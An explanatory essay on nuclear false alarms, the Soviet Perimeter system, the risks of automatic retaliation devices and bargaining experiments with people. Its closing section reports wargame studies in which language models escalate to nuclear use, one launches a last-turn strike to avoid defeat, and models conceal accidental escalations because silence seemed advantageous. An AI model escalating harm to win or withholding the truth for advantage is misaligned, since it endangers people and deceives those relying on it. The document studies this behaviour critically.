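On the night of 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer indicated that a satellite had detected an American missile launch and, a few minutes later, several more. The crew at the satellite command centre found no fault in the equipment or software, but the satellite's visual picture did not confirm a launch. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, also thought that the United States was unlikely to attack without warning, that it would not attack with only a few missiles, and that a system in service for only nine months could easily be wrong. He reported a false alarm. PBS estimates that the alarm lasted less than ten minutes. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

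Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, and Chatham House, a British research institute, says the alarm could "very easily" have led to nuclear retaliation. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) argues that this is exaggerated. Podvig says several higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. He argues that at worst the leaders would have issued the preliminary command that makes a later launch possible. Korobushin testified that Soviet forces prepared to launch before American warheads landed, which counts against Podvig's claim about waiting. But Korobushin's timetable included radar confirmation, and the radars would have found nothing, so Podvig is probably right that a launch was unlikely.

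On 25 January 1995, a research rocket took off from northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. Norway had announced the launch, but Podvig thinks the notice probably did not reach the Russian radar operators. The rocket was much larger than earlier ones from the site and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, where an early-warning radar detected it. The risk analyst Anthony Barrett writes in *False Alarms, True Dangers?* (RAND, 2016) that its path reportedly resembled that of a submarine-launched missile sent to disable Russian warning systems before a larger attack. According to PBS, Russia's satellites showed no American launches, which resolved the alarm, probably in under ten minutes.

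President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal through which Russian leaders authorise the preliminary command. Podvig doubts that he did. No knowledgeable, disinterested source has confirmed the story, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin the day after the launch.

In the 1970s, a technical malfunction sent a "preliminary command" to about thirty command centres, but only one missile division obeyed it. The command was less dangerous than its name suggests. Podvig explains that Yarynich used the term for an order to raise the alert level, not for the command that lets missiles launch. No attack had been reported, so the officers faced no countdown. If machines had received the order instead, all of the units would have gone on alert.

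The known Soviet false alarm with the tightest deadline occurred on 13 January 1978, while the commander of a radar site in the Far East was demonstrating his equipment to a senior party official. He ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and the General Staff and every command centre below it received a warning of a Chinese missile attack. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

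### What an automatic device would have done

The table applies the two triggers to these incidents, assuming that the warning trigger acts on the alarm people received and does not wait for a second source.

| Incident | What went wrong | Time before the alarm ended | Warning trigger | Detonation trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Malfunction sent an alert order | No countdown | Does not fire | Does not fire |
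| January 1978 | Training data went out as real | Until 7 minutes before "impact" | Fires | Does not fire |
| November 1979 | Test data reached live screens | 6 to 8 minutes | Fires | Does not fire |
| June 1980 | Chip inserted false numbers | 32 minutes on 3 June | Fires | Does not fire |
| September 1983 | Satellite software misread light | Probably under 10 minutes | Fires | Does not fire |
| January 1995 | Launch notice went astray | Probably under 10 minutes | Fires if one missile is enough | Does not fire |

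A stricter warning trigger would require satellites and radars to detect the same attack independently. It would probably have rejected all these alarms if it received data directly from the sensors. If it relied on NORAD's processed messages, the faulty chip could still have set it off.

Even when two sensors work correctly, their data don't show why somebody has launched a missile. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United States. Barrett mentions a similar danger from long-range American missiles carrying conventional warheads. In such cases, satellites and radars would both correctly detect the missile, but a device that treated their agreement as proof of nuclear war would be wrong.

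None of the alarms in the table would have activated the detonation trigger, because nothing exploded. The known accidents with Soviet weapons that Podvig lists would not have activated it either. In 1977, for example, a missile exploded while a submarine crew was loading it in Kamchatka, and its nuclear warhead landed undamaged in the water. But a false warning could still matter if it led frightened leaders to switch the device on, which would remove one of its safeguards.

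A limited strike is harder for this trigger to handle. According to Podvig, Soviet leaders might not have retaliated for a single nuclear explosion, presumably because they would have thought it accidental. A machine could make the same allowance only by requiring more explosions, which would give it the same weakness as Kahn's threshold of five. An accidental nuclear explosion at a base near the capital could also meet both conditions, since the blast might cut communications with the leadership.

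A fault in a shared component could also trigger several false warnings at once. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors at the GAO, called the communications segment the most critical part of the computer system because every message passed through it. If one component handled both the explosion reports and the checks on the lines, a single fault could falsely report explosions and lost contact at the same time.

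A device meant to force an agreement could not guard against false alarms by checking for an explosion, because failed talks do not cause one. It would rely on messages, so it would be exposed to the kind of fault that caused the alarm of June 1980.

### How Dead Hand could receive a false signal

Barrett used fault trees to study how the United States and Russia could start a nuclear war by mistake. A fault tree starts with a disaster and works back to the events that could combine to cause it. Its branches meet at AND gates, where all of the events must occur, or OR gates, where any one is enough.

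For Perimeter to cause a mistaken launch, Barrett's tree requires all of the following:

- Russia has a working system.
- Its leaders believe they are in a crisis or conventional war with the United States.
- They switch the system on.
- It receives false signs of an attack.
- The operator lets the launch proceed.

The false signs are an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of command communications, and the two must occur close together. Either a terrorist bomb or a meteoroid causes the apparent explosion. The loss of communications could come from a cyberattack, other criminal activity or a technical accident.

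Barrett gives no probabilities, but the tree shows how they would combine. If the system exists, the chance of a mistaken launch is

P(crisis) × P(switched on) × P(false signs) × P(operator launches),

with each probability taken on the assumption that the earlier events have happened. Making the system fully automatic sets the last term to 1. If the operator would have launched only one time in ten, removing him makes a mistaken launch ten times as likely.

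Suppose that on any day there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a communications failure. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both on the same day is 1 in 100 million. But if the explosion cuts communications half the time, the chance of both is 1 in 200,000, which is 500 times greater. Requiring two signs of an attack therefore gives much less protection against false alarms when one event can cause both.

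Exploding meteoroids can be mistaken for nuclear blasts, but they are less likely to trigger Perimeter than their frequency suggests. Barrett cites estimates that about eight a year explode with the energy of at least a kiloton of TNT, and that about one a year reaches 20 kilotons, roughly the size of an early atomic bomb. In October 1990, American satellites detected a possible nuclear explosion over the Pacific, and the Defense Department took several months to establish that it was a meteoroid. But few meteoroids would explode near Moscow, and they would not produce the radioactivity that Perimeter's sensors reportedly look for.

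In Barrett's scenario, Russian leaders have secretly switched on the system during a standoff with NATO, and apparent cyberattacks are already disrupting communications. Terrorists explode a nuclear weapon near Washington and, two minutes later, another near Moscow, which produces radioactivity. The official in the bunker feels the second blast, finds he has lost contact with headquarters, and has an hour to decide whether to attack the United States. Since he hasn't heard about the Washington explosion, he lacks the best evidence that the United States was not responsible. He might still wonder why only one bomb had exploded, but a fully automatic system would already have launched.

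Barrett also considers an attack by another country, such as China, that could destroy command posts and communications together. Keeping Perimeter off the internet would not make it immune to sabotage. In 2008, a foreign intelligence agency got into classified American military systems through an infected flash drive plugged into a military laptop.

### How small risks add up

An alarm can be very reliable and still usually be wrong. Suppose the daily chance of a false alarm is 1 in 10,000, the daily chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000,000, and the system never misses an attack. In a million days it would produce about 100 false alarms and one real one. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

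0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1 per cent. That system would raise a false alarm only once every 27 years on average. American command posts received warnings of imaginary mass attacks in November 1979 and again on 3 and 6 June 1980.

If a second, independent set of sensors wrongly confirmed only one false alarm in 1,000, an alarm confirmed by both sets would have about a 91 per cent chance of being real. During a crisis in which the daily chance of attack had risen to 1 in 10,000, even an unconfirmed alarm would be real half the time. Petrov was in effect taking the circumstances into account in this way when he judged that an attack out of nowhere was unlikely. A simple warning trigger would treat an alarm the same way whether or not there was a crisis.

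A device that is unlikely to misfire in any one year can also become dangerous if its owner keeps it running. If the chance of an accident is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A machine with a 1 per cent chance of misfiring each year has about a 39 per cent chance of misfiring at least once over 50 years. If two countries each have such a machine and the machines fail independently, the chance that at least one misfires in that time is about 63 per cent. Cutting a single machine's annual risk to 0.5 per cent still leaves about a 22 per cent chance over 50 years. All three 50-year probabilities are far above the 0.76 per cent limit in the bargaining example where the catastrophe was a loss of 1,000 units.

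Rival machines might also set each other off. If two independent machines each destroy only the other country, the chance that both misfire within 50 years is about 16 per cent. But if each responds automatically to an attack by the other, one accident is enough to fire both, and the chance that both countries are destroyed rises to 63 per cent. After the alarms of June 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might react to signs of an American alert and start a chain reaction. One official said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

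### Whether good organisations can prevent accidents

These calculations treat the accident rate as fixed, although careful people might be able to reduce it almost to zero. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, however careful people are. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows so quickly from the last that people have little chance to stop a failure from spreading. Extra safety equipment may not help, because it adds more parts that can interact. NORAD's line check is an example, since a feature intended to show that communications were working produced the false warning of an attack.

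Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, that handle dangerous technology with very few accidents. They argued that an organisation can be highly reliable if its leaders put safety first, its staff train constantly, and it has backup people and equipment and learns from mistakes.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many dangerous incidents, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war seemed to favour the optimists. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells one from the Cuban missile crisis. When American forces went on higher alert, an Atlas missile was ready for a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The Air Force put nuclear warheads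 on other missiles at the base and then launched the test missile as planned, although the Soviet Union might have mistaken it for an attack.

Sagan also argued that organisations have reasons not to learn. Admitting a serious flaw can damage careers and budgets, so officials prefer to blame a cheap chip or a careless individual. Before the 1979 alarm, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing software but was refused for lack of funds. It got a separate test facility only after the simulated attack appeared on live screens.

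The incidents also partly support the optimists. In June 1980 NORAD did not send up fighters, although it had done so seven months earlier. It later changed the format of the line-check message, and Strategic Air Command told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with data taken directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people had correctly judged the false data. But false reports were still occurring when GAO (1985) testified on the warning system.

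Sagan's argument that failures will keep happening is more convincing than the optimists' case, though the optimists can point out that people contained every failure. That record offers limited reassurance about an automatic device, because people had time to compare sources and the authority to do nothing. An automatic device removes both, deliberately making the system more tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms.

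### What a clean record can prove

As far as is publicly known, no device that launches nuclear weapons without a human decision has fired. This is weak evidence that such devices are safe, since it is unclear whether any country has operated one for long. Perimeter entered service in 1985, but it is normally semi-dormant, and the best evidence suggests that it has depended on a crew.

Even if Perimeter had been fully automatic and switched on for 40 years, the absence of an accident would not show that the risk was small. A machine with a 1 per cent annual risk of an accident has about a 67 per cent chance of running for 40 years without one. A machine with a 7 per cent annual risk has about a 5 per cent chance. Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. No country could run a system long enough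 to confirm that it met this standard.

Nobody would survive the accidental firing of a true doomsday machine, so people can only observe a history in which no such machine has fired, whether the risk was large or small.

The false-alarm record is incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD did not keep records of false messages caused by its own equipment, although its officials thought there were two or three a year. Podvig calls the Soviet record fragmentary and relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, but he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

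The record of false alarms could also make automatic devices look worse than they would be. Engineers can tolerate false alarms in a warning system if they expect officers to check them, and would presumably set a higher threshold for a machine that acted alone. But a higher threshold makes the machine more likely to miss a real attack, and its owner wants retaliation to be certain.

### Whether assured retaliation makes a crisis safer

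The best argument for a system like Perimeter is that it may prevent more mistakes than it causes. Leaders who trust it to retaliate can wait to find out whether a warning is real. Yarynich and Zheleznyakov said this was its purpose. Barrett accepts that a reliable Dead Hand could therefore be safer than launching on warning.

Suppose a crisis carries a 1 per cent chance of a serious false alarm. If frightened leaders would launch in response to one such alarm in ten, the risk of a mistaken launch is 0.1 per cent. If an automatic system that assures retaliation reduces that rate to one in fifty, the risk falls to 0.02 per cent. The system makes the crisis safer if its own chance of misfiring is below 0.08 per cent, or 1 in 1,250.

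The United States also faced pressure to launch early. The National Security Archive (2019) describes a debate in the late 1970s over whether to launch missiles while an attack was under way. Richard Garwin, a scientist who advised the government, thought the option would strengthen deterrence, while Fred Iklé, later a senior Reagan official, publicly attacked it. In a directive, the Reagan administration said the United States should not rely on launching on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but should leave Soviet planners uncertain about what it would do.

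A country can, however, assure retaliation without making it automatic. Podvig cites a Soviet document which assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country with enough surviving weapons and a protected crew to order their use can wait before retaliating. Full automation adds only the assurance that the crew will not refuse to give the order, and it removes their chance to recognise a mistake.

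Perimeter also has not led Russia to give up the option of launching early. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain, and that actual procedures may not have changed much.

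The argument also applies only to a device that retaliates after an attack. A device that fires when talks fail does not help a government wait out a doubtful missile warning, and it adds a new deadline to the crisis.

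## Experiments with people and with language models

No experiment seems to have put people in a negotiation where catastrophe follows automatically if they fail to agree. Researchers have tested only parts of that situation, using small sums of money, imagined crises and, more recently, language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude).

| Experiment | What causes the harm | What is missing |
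|---|---|---|
| Trucking game | A player shuts a gate on the other | Nothing fires by itself |
| Surveys about Estonia | A computer launches a nuclear weapon if NATO acts | Negotiation and real danger |
| Shared-target games | The group misses a target | A party that built the threat to gain from it |
| Crises played by language models | Either side escalates | Any way for a side to bind itself |

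### The trucking game

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss asked pairs of women to imagine that they ran two trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. According to *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016), each woman started with $4 and earned 60 cents whenever her truck reached its destination, minus 1 cent for every second of the trip. The main road was the quickest route for both, but it had a stretch only one truck wide, which they entered from opposite ends. If they met there, one had to back up. Each could instead take a long, winding road, but she would lose 10 cents on the trip. Sharing the main road was therefore better than the detour as long as the trip took less than 70 seconds, including any waiting.

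In some pairs only Acme had a gate, which could shut Bolt out of the main road. In others both women had gates, or neither did. Pairs without gates soon learned to share the road and made about $2 between them over 20 trips. Pairs with one gate lost about $4, and pairs with two lost nearly $9.

A gate blocks only the rival, so under the bargaining models it should get its owner better terms. When only Acme had a gate, she did better than Bolt but still earned less than she would have in a pair with no gates. According to *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023), both players did better when only one of them could make threats than when both could, so Bolt was better off facing Acme's gate without one of her own.

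Deutsch and Krauss repeated the experiment in 1962 with players who could talk to each other, but merely having the chance to talk made little difference. *The Face of Bargaining*, which compares optional with compulsory communication, also reports that pairs had the most trouble agreeing when both could make threats, had somewhat less when only one could, and earned as much as possible only when neither could.

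It is unclear how much can be learned about threats from this game. Shutting a gate carries out a threat instead of making one, and players in the original version could not announce what would make them shut it. Even without gates, they could hurt each other by refusing to back up. They were also playing for imaginary money, and Philip Gallo found in 1966 that pairs with gates cooperated much more when the money was real. In some other bargaining experiments, threats improved the results because players used them to signal what they wanted and to coordinate.

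*Resource Dilemma Games* also cites later studies in which players often learned to cope with the gates and earned more as the game went on. The owner of a doomsday machine could not learn this way, because the machine could be used only once.

The game is better evidence about rivalry than about automatic catastrophe, because a player may shut a gate to get through first, whereas nobody gains by setting off a doomsday machine. But the result counts against the idea that a party facing a threat should always develop a matching threat of its own.

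### An automated threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a threat is more believable when a machine will carry it out. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. All respondents first read a version in which he does not mention nuclear weapons. They then read one in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO has ignored the warning.

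Half the respondents in the first study were told that Putin would make the final decision to launch. The other half were told that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detected the missiles or aircraft. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line, and said whether they would support the UK in crossing it.

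Schwartz and Horowitz put these questions to 800 members of the UK public in September 2023. An explicit nuclear threat had a large effect even without automation. Of the respondents, 35 per cent thought nuclear use was more likely than not when Putin was vague, and 56 per cent thought so when he was explicit. Support for crossing the red line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

Automation strengthened the threat further. People who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Among those who read about the AI system, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the red line, compared with 10.9 per cent of the other group.

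These results came from strongly worded descriptions. One sentence in the automated version gave the final decision to a computer "rather than Putin", although a real system might well have an override. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence, and the matching one about Putin, before surveying about 1,060 more people in February 2024. They used the new wording again in October 2024 with 117 Members of Parliament (MPs), each of whom read all three versions. The table shows what automation added to an explicit threat.

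| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | No significant change | Lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent whether Putin or a computer would decide, but automation made them about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. The average shift on the survey's seven-point scale was only 0.18 points, and chance alone would produce a shift at least this large about 4 per cent of the time (a p-value of about 0.04). The paper's wording suggests that the test was only for an effect in the predicted direction. A test for a change in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.08,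 above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The 9-point difference would be statistically significant on either test.

Oddly, automation made MPs more willing to give in without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could reason with, and preferred not to take the risk. Or they may have thought that backing down from an unprecedented AI system would be easier to explain to voters. If the second explanation is right, automation would help a threatener even without making the threat more credible.

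*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) summarises the project as showing that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. The public surveys support the claim about credibility well. The evidence on backing down comes from the strongly worded 2023 survey and a small effect among MPs, while the 2024 public survey found no significant difference.

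#### When people also expect accidents

The answers about accidents complicate these results. A target deciding whether to comply should consider how much compliance would reduce the danger, as well as how dangerous defiance would be. In 2023, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, but it also raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by over 13 points if NATO did not. On those figures, complying would reduce the perceived danger no more with an automated system than with Putin in control.

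The MPs' answers show a similar pattern. With Putin in control, they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent if NATO crossed the line, and the chance of an accident at 26.3 per cent, a gap of 12.2 points. With the computer in control, the gap was 10.9 points.

Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident might itself persuade a target to back down. Backing down would make sense if it got the machine switched off. But in their scenario, Russia might want to keep it running as long as its troops stayed in Estonia, and NATO would face the risk of an accident throughout.

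#### Backlash and what the surveys leave open

Explicit nuclear threats also provoked a backlash among the public, whether or not a machine would carry them out. Compared with the vague warning, they made people see Russia as more threatening. They also made people more willing to raise defence spending significantly and less willing to give up the UK's nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not significantly strengthen this reaction, perhaps because people were already so alarmed that it could hardly grow. Schwartz and Horowitz note that a country that makes such a threat may benefit at once, while the target's higher military spending takes years to have an effect.

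In the scenario, British and American intelligence had confirmed that Russia had switched the system on, so respondents did not have to wonder whether it existed. The history of Perimeter suggests that a real target would rarely be so sure, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that uncertainty could weaken the threat. The respondents were also in no danger, and people may behave differently in a crisis from how they predict in a questionnaire.

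Putin's threat was also tied to a military act, not to failed talks. Radar can detect a missile or an aircraft, and NATO could comply by doing nothing. If the device punished a failure to agree, the threat would be compellence, since NATO would have to sign something to avoid disaster, and everyone would see it had given in. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that their own scenario could count as compellence too, because NATO would have to abandon its promise to defend Estonia. But the surveys offered respondents no terms to accept or reject, so they do not show whether a machine can get its owner a better deal.

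### Groups that lose everything if they miss a target

In another set of experiments, a group that fails to cooperate can actually lose its money. The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the first in 2008, as a model of climate change. They divided people into groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and the group needed €120 by the end. If the group reached that target, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. Otherwise, they had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing that too, depending on the group.

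Each player's equal share of the target was €20. The table compares what a player would keep if everybody paid that share with what the player would keep, on average, if nobody paid.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Everybody pays €20 | Nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 |

Reaching the target clearly benefited the players only when the risk was 90 per cent. Even then, only about half the groups reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. Each player would rather someone else made up the shortfall, and the group fails if enough players wait for the others.

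*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people contributed more when the risk was high, but that most groups narrowly missed the target. This is the worst result for the players, because they give up money and still risk losing the rest. If a group facing a 90 per cent risk collects €118, each member has about €20 left but keeps only about €2 on average, compared with about €4 if nobody had contributed.

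This is some of the best evidence that making failure worse can make agreement more likely, but it also shows why that may not be enough. At a 10 per cent chance of loss, players who ignored the target would keep €36 on average. If somebody raised the chance to 90 per cent to encourage cooperation, and half the groups succeeded while the other half failed narrowly, players would average about €11. The threat would produce more agreement but leave players much poorer, not counting any benefit from reaching the target itself.

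Players may also share the burden unfairly. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a version in which players started with between €20 and €60. Those who started with less contributed a larger share of their money. A shared danger can therefore produce an agreement that favours the side that was already better off.

#### Why a clear trigger helps

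In Milinski's game the players knew exactly how much they had to raise. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people know there is a dangerous threshold but not where it is. (This is the economist Scott Barrett, not Anthony Barrett, who drew the fault trees for accidental nuclear war.) Groups almost always avoided disaster when they knew the threshold, even if they were unsure how bad the disaster would be. When they were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

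Suppose ten people can each contribute money to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them 50 units, and they know that preventing it takes 100 units in total. If any nine of them give 10 each, the tenth does best to give 10 too, because that avoids a loss of 50. But a person who gives 10 when nobody else contributes wastes the money. Economists call this a coordination game because each person wants to contribute if the others will.

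If the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 150 units, with every point equally likely, each extra unit paid within that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This saves the person who pays it 0.5 units on average but costs them 1. No one has a reason to pay, whatever the others do, even though each unit saves the whole group 5 on average. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each person does better by not cooperating, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all cooperated.

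Not knowing the size of the disaster does not have the same effect. If the disaster is equally likely to cost each person 25 or 75 units, the average loss is still 50, so a final payment of 10 is still worth making.

A little uncertainty about the threshold may do no harm. If the threshold lies somewhere between 90 and 110, each unit contributed reduces the chance of disaster by five percentage points and saves the contributor 2.5 units on average, more than the one unit given. In this example, if the range is wider than 50 units, each unit saves less on average than the contributor gives. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a "dividing line" in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and found that behaviour in the laboratory was highly sensitive to uncertainty near it.

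Other experiments support the main finding. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups generally did worse when the threshold was uncertain, and worst when they didn't even know how likely each possible threshold was. They did better if members showed early that they were willing to contribute and to share the burden fairly. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this work and concludes that an uncertain threshold makes disaster almost inevitable in these games, though people still cooperate more than they do with no threshold.

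These success rates look higher than Milinski's 50 per cent, although his players also knew their target. Communication may explain some of the difference, because Barrett and Dannenberg let players propose a group target and pledge contributions before they paid. In experiments like this, people's payments closely match their pledges when groups know the threshold, but when groups do not know it, people tend to pledge less than they proposed and pay less than they pledged.

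A device meant to force an agreement should therefore have a trigger that everyone understands. A demand that both governments sign a particular text by midnight is fairly clear, but if the demand is for "serious progress", each side might hope that the concessions already made are enough. Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance is deliberately vague about when disaster will strike, which makes a ruinous threat easier to believe. In the threshold games, though, vagueness also gives each player a reason to hold out a little longer. This reason may be weaker for two governments, because each bears a much larger share of the total loss than a player in a group of ten and so has more reason to act alone.

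These games test a mutual-harm device under nearly the most favourable conditions for it to work. The experimenter sets the danger, so the players have no enemy to resent, and none of them can use the danger to demand 90 per cent of the money. The "catastrophe" costs each person tens of euros at most, so the experimenters can repeat it with many groups.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

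Because researchers can't put people in a real nuclear crisis, some have language models play the leaders in a simulated one. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some started arms races, and in rare cases the game ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. In another early experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

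Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, then ran a longer and more detailed contest, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led opposing fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

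On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The two sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Whichever side escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

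#### How often they used nuclear weapons

Payne reports that at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Tactical weapons are meant for military targets in the area of the fighting. Claude reached that level in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

These figures may overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a model that only made the threat would still count as having passed the level of a limited strike. Three times, a model made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon.

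All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game in which, according to the instructions, whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because a simulated accident escalated a less extreme choice to all-out war. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never did.

#### Whether threats produced concessions

Payne counted 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27 per cent. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats but often did not carry them out, and its opponents came to treat it as a bluffer in their written reasoning. Its threats still had about the same success rate as Claude's (27 against 29 per cent), although Claude made only 34 and carried them out more consistently.

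When opponents de-escalated, they only reduced the violence. Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return all its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which models did 45 times.

Payne's count does not quite support his conclusion that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Opponents de-escalated after 27 per cent of threats, but the other 73 per cent includes cases in which they carried on at the same level. If one side threatens to retaliate for a nuclear strike and the other keeps fighting with tanks, the threat may have worked. Payne also gives no comparable rate for turns without a threat, so the 27 per cent could mean that threats helped, if the usual rate is 15 per cent, or that they made things worse, if it is 40 per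 cent.

The rules also help explain why nobody made concessions. Moving down the scale usually meant losing territory, and the games offered no reward for compromise. In one scenario, whoever held more territory at the deadline would win an entire mineral concession, and the instructions ruled out a partial victory. Under such rules, winning was a reasonable interpretation of a model's task.

Models that believed each other's threats were not always cautious. When Claude played itself, both sides rated the other's threats as highly credible, but the game reached nuclear weapons on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their game lasted all 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game of each kind, we can conclude only that both outcomes are possible when each side finds the other's threats credible.

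#### What a deadline did

Nine of the games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win. Half of these twelve ended well before the deadline because one side had already built a winning lead. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two kinds of game.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
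| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest action, on a scale up to 1,000 | 175 | 900 |

GPT-5.2 was losing one game on the last turn. It acknowledged that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but reasoned that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Its opponents had often taken its earlier restraint as a sign that it would not launch one.

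This should worry anyone who hopes that a deadline will bring agreement, because a side that expects to lose when time runs out has little reason to be careful on the last turn. But Payne's deadlines punished only the side that was behind, whereas a mutual-harm device would punish both. The games therefore more closely resemble a demand-tied device, where meeting the deadline means accepting bad terms.

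The instructions may have had as much effect as the deadline. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two, because the deadline games used different scenarios from the others. The instructions in one deadline game told the leader that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and those in another that a threat to the regime meant considering all options despite the taboo on nuclear use.

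#### Accidents that nobody admitted

Payne also built accidents into the game. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, including one that only signalled or threatened nuclear use, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the computer would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. The chance depended on the model's own estimate of the risk of miscalculation. When the computer changed an action, it told the model about the accident but showed the opponent only the more extreme action.

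Small risks accumulated quickly, with accidents on 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes and described its plan as strictly limited to military targets, but an accident turned the strikes into an all-out attack.

The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents when an escalation was unintended, but none ever did. Some reasoned that staying silent could be an advantage. After one accident, for example, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might now think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. Opponents tended to interpret accidents as evidence of an aggressive or unreliable leader.

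Admitting the accident might not have helped, because a side that had escalated on purpose could also call it an accident. Still, Schelling's kind of threat depends on both sides being able to reduce the danger when one gives way, and that is much harder if neither can tell an accident from an attack.

#### Questions without an opponent

Jensen and colleagues published a much larger test in August 2026. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, whether the text included extra sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike. They asked eight American and Chinese models each of the resulting questions five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

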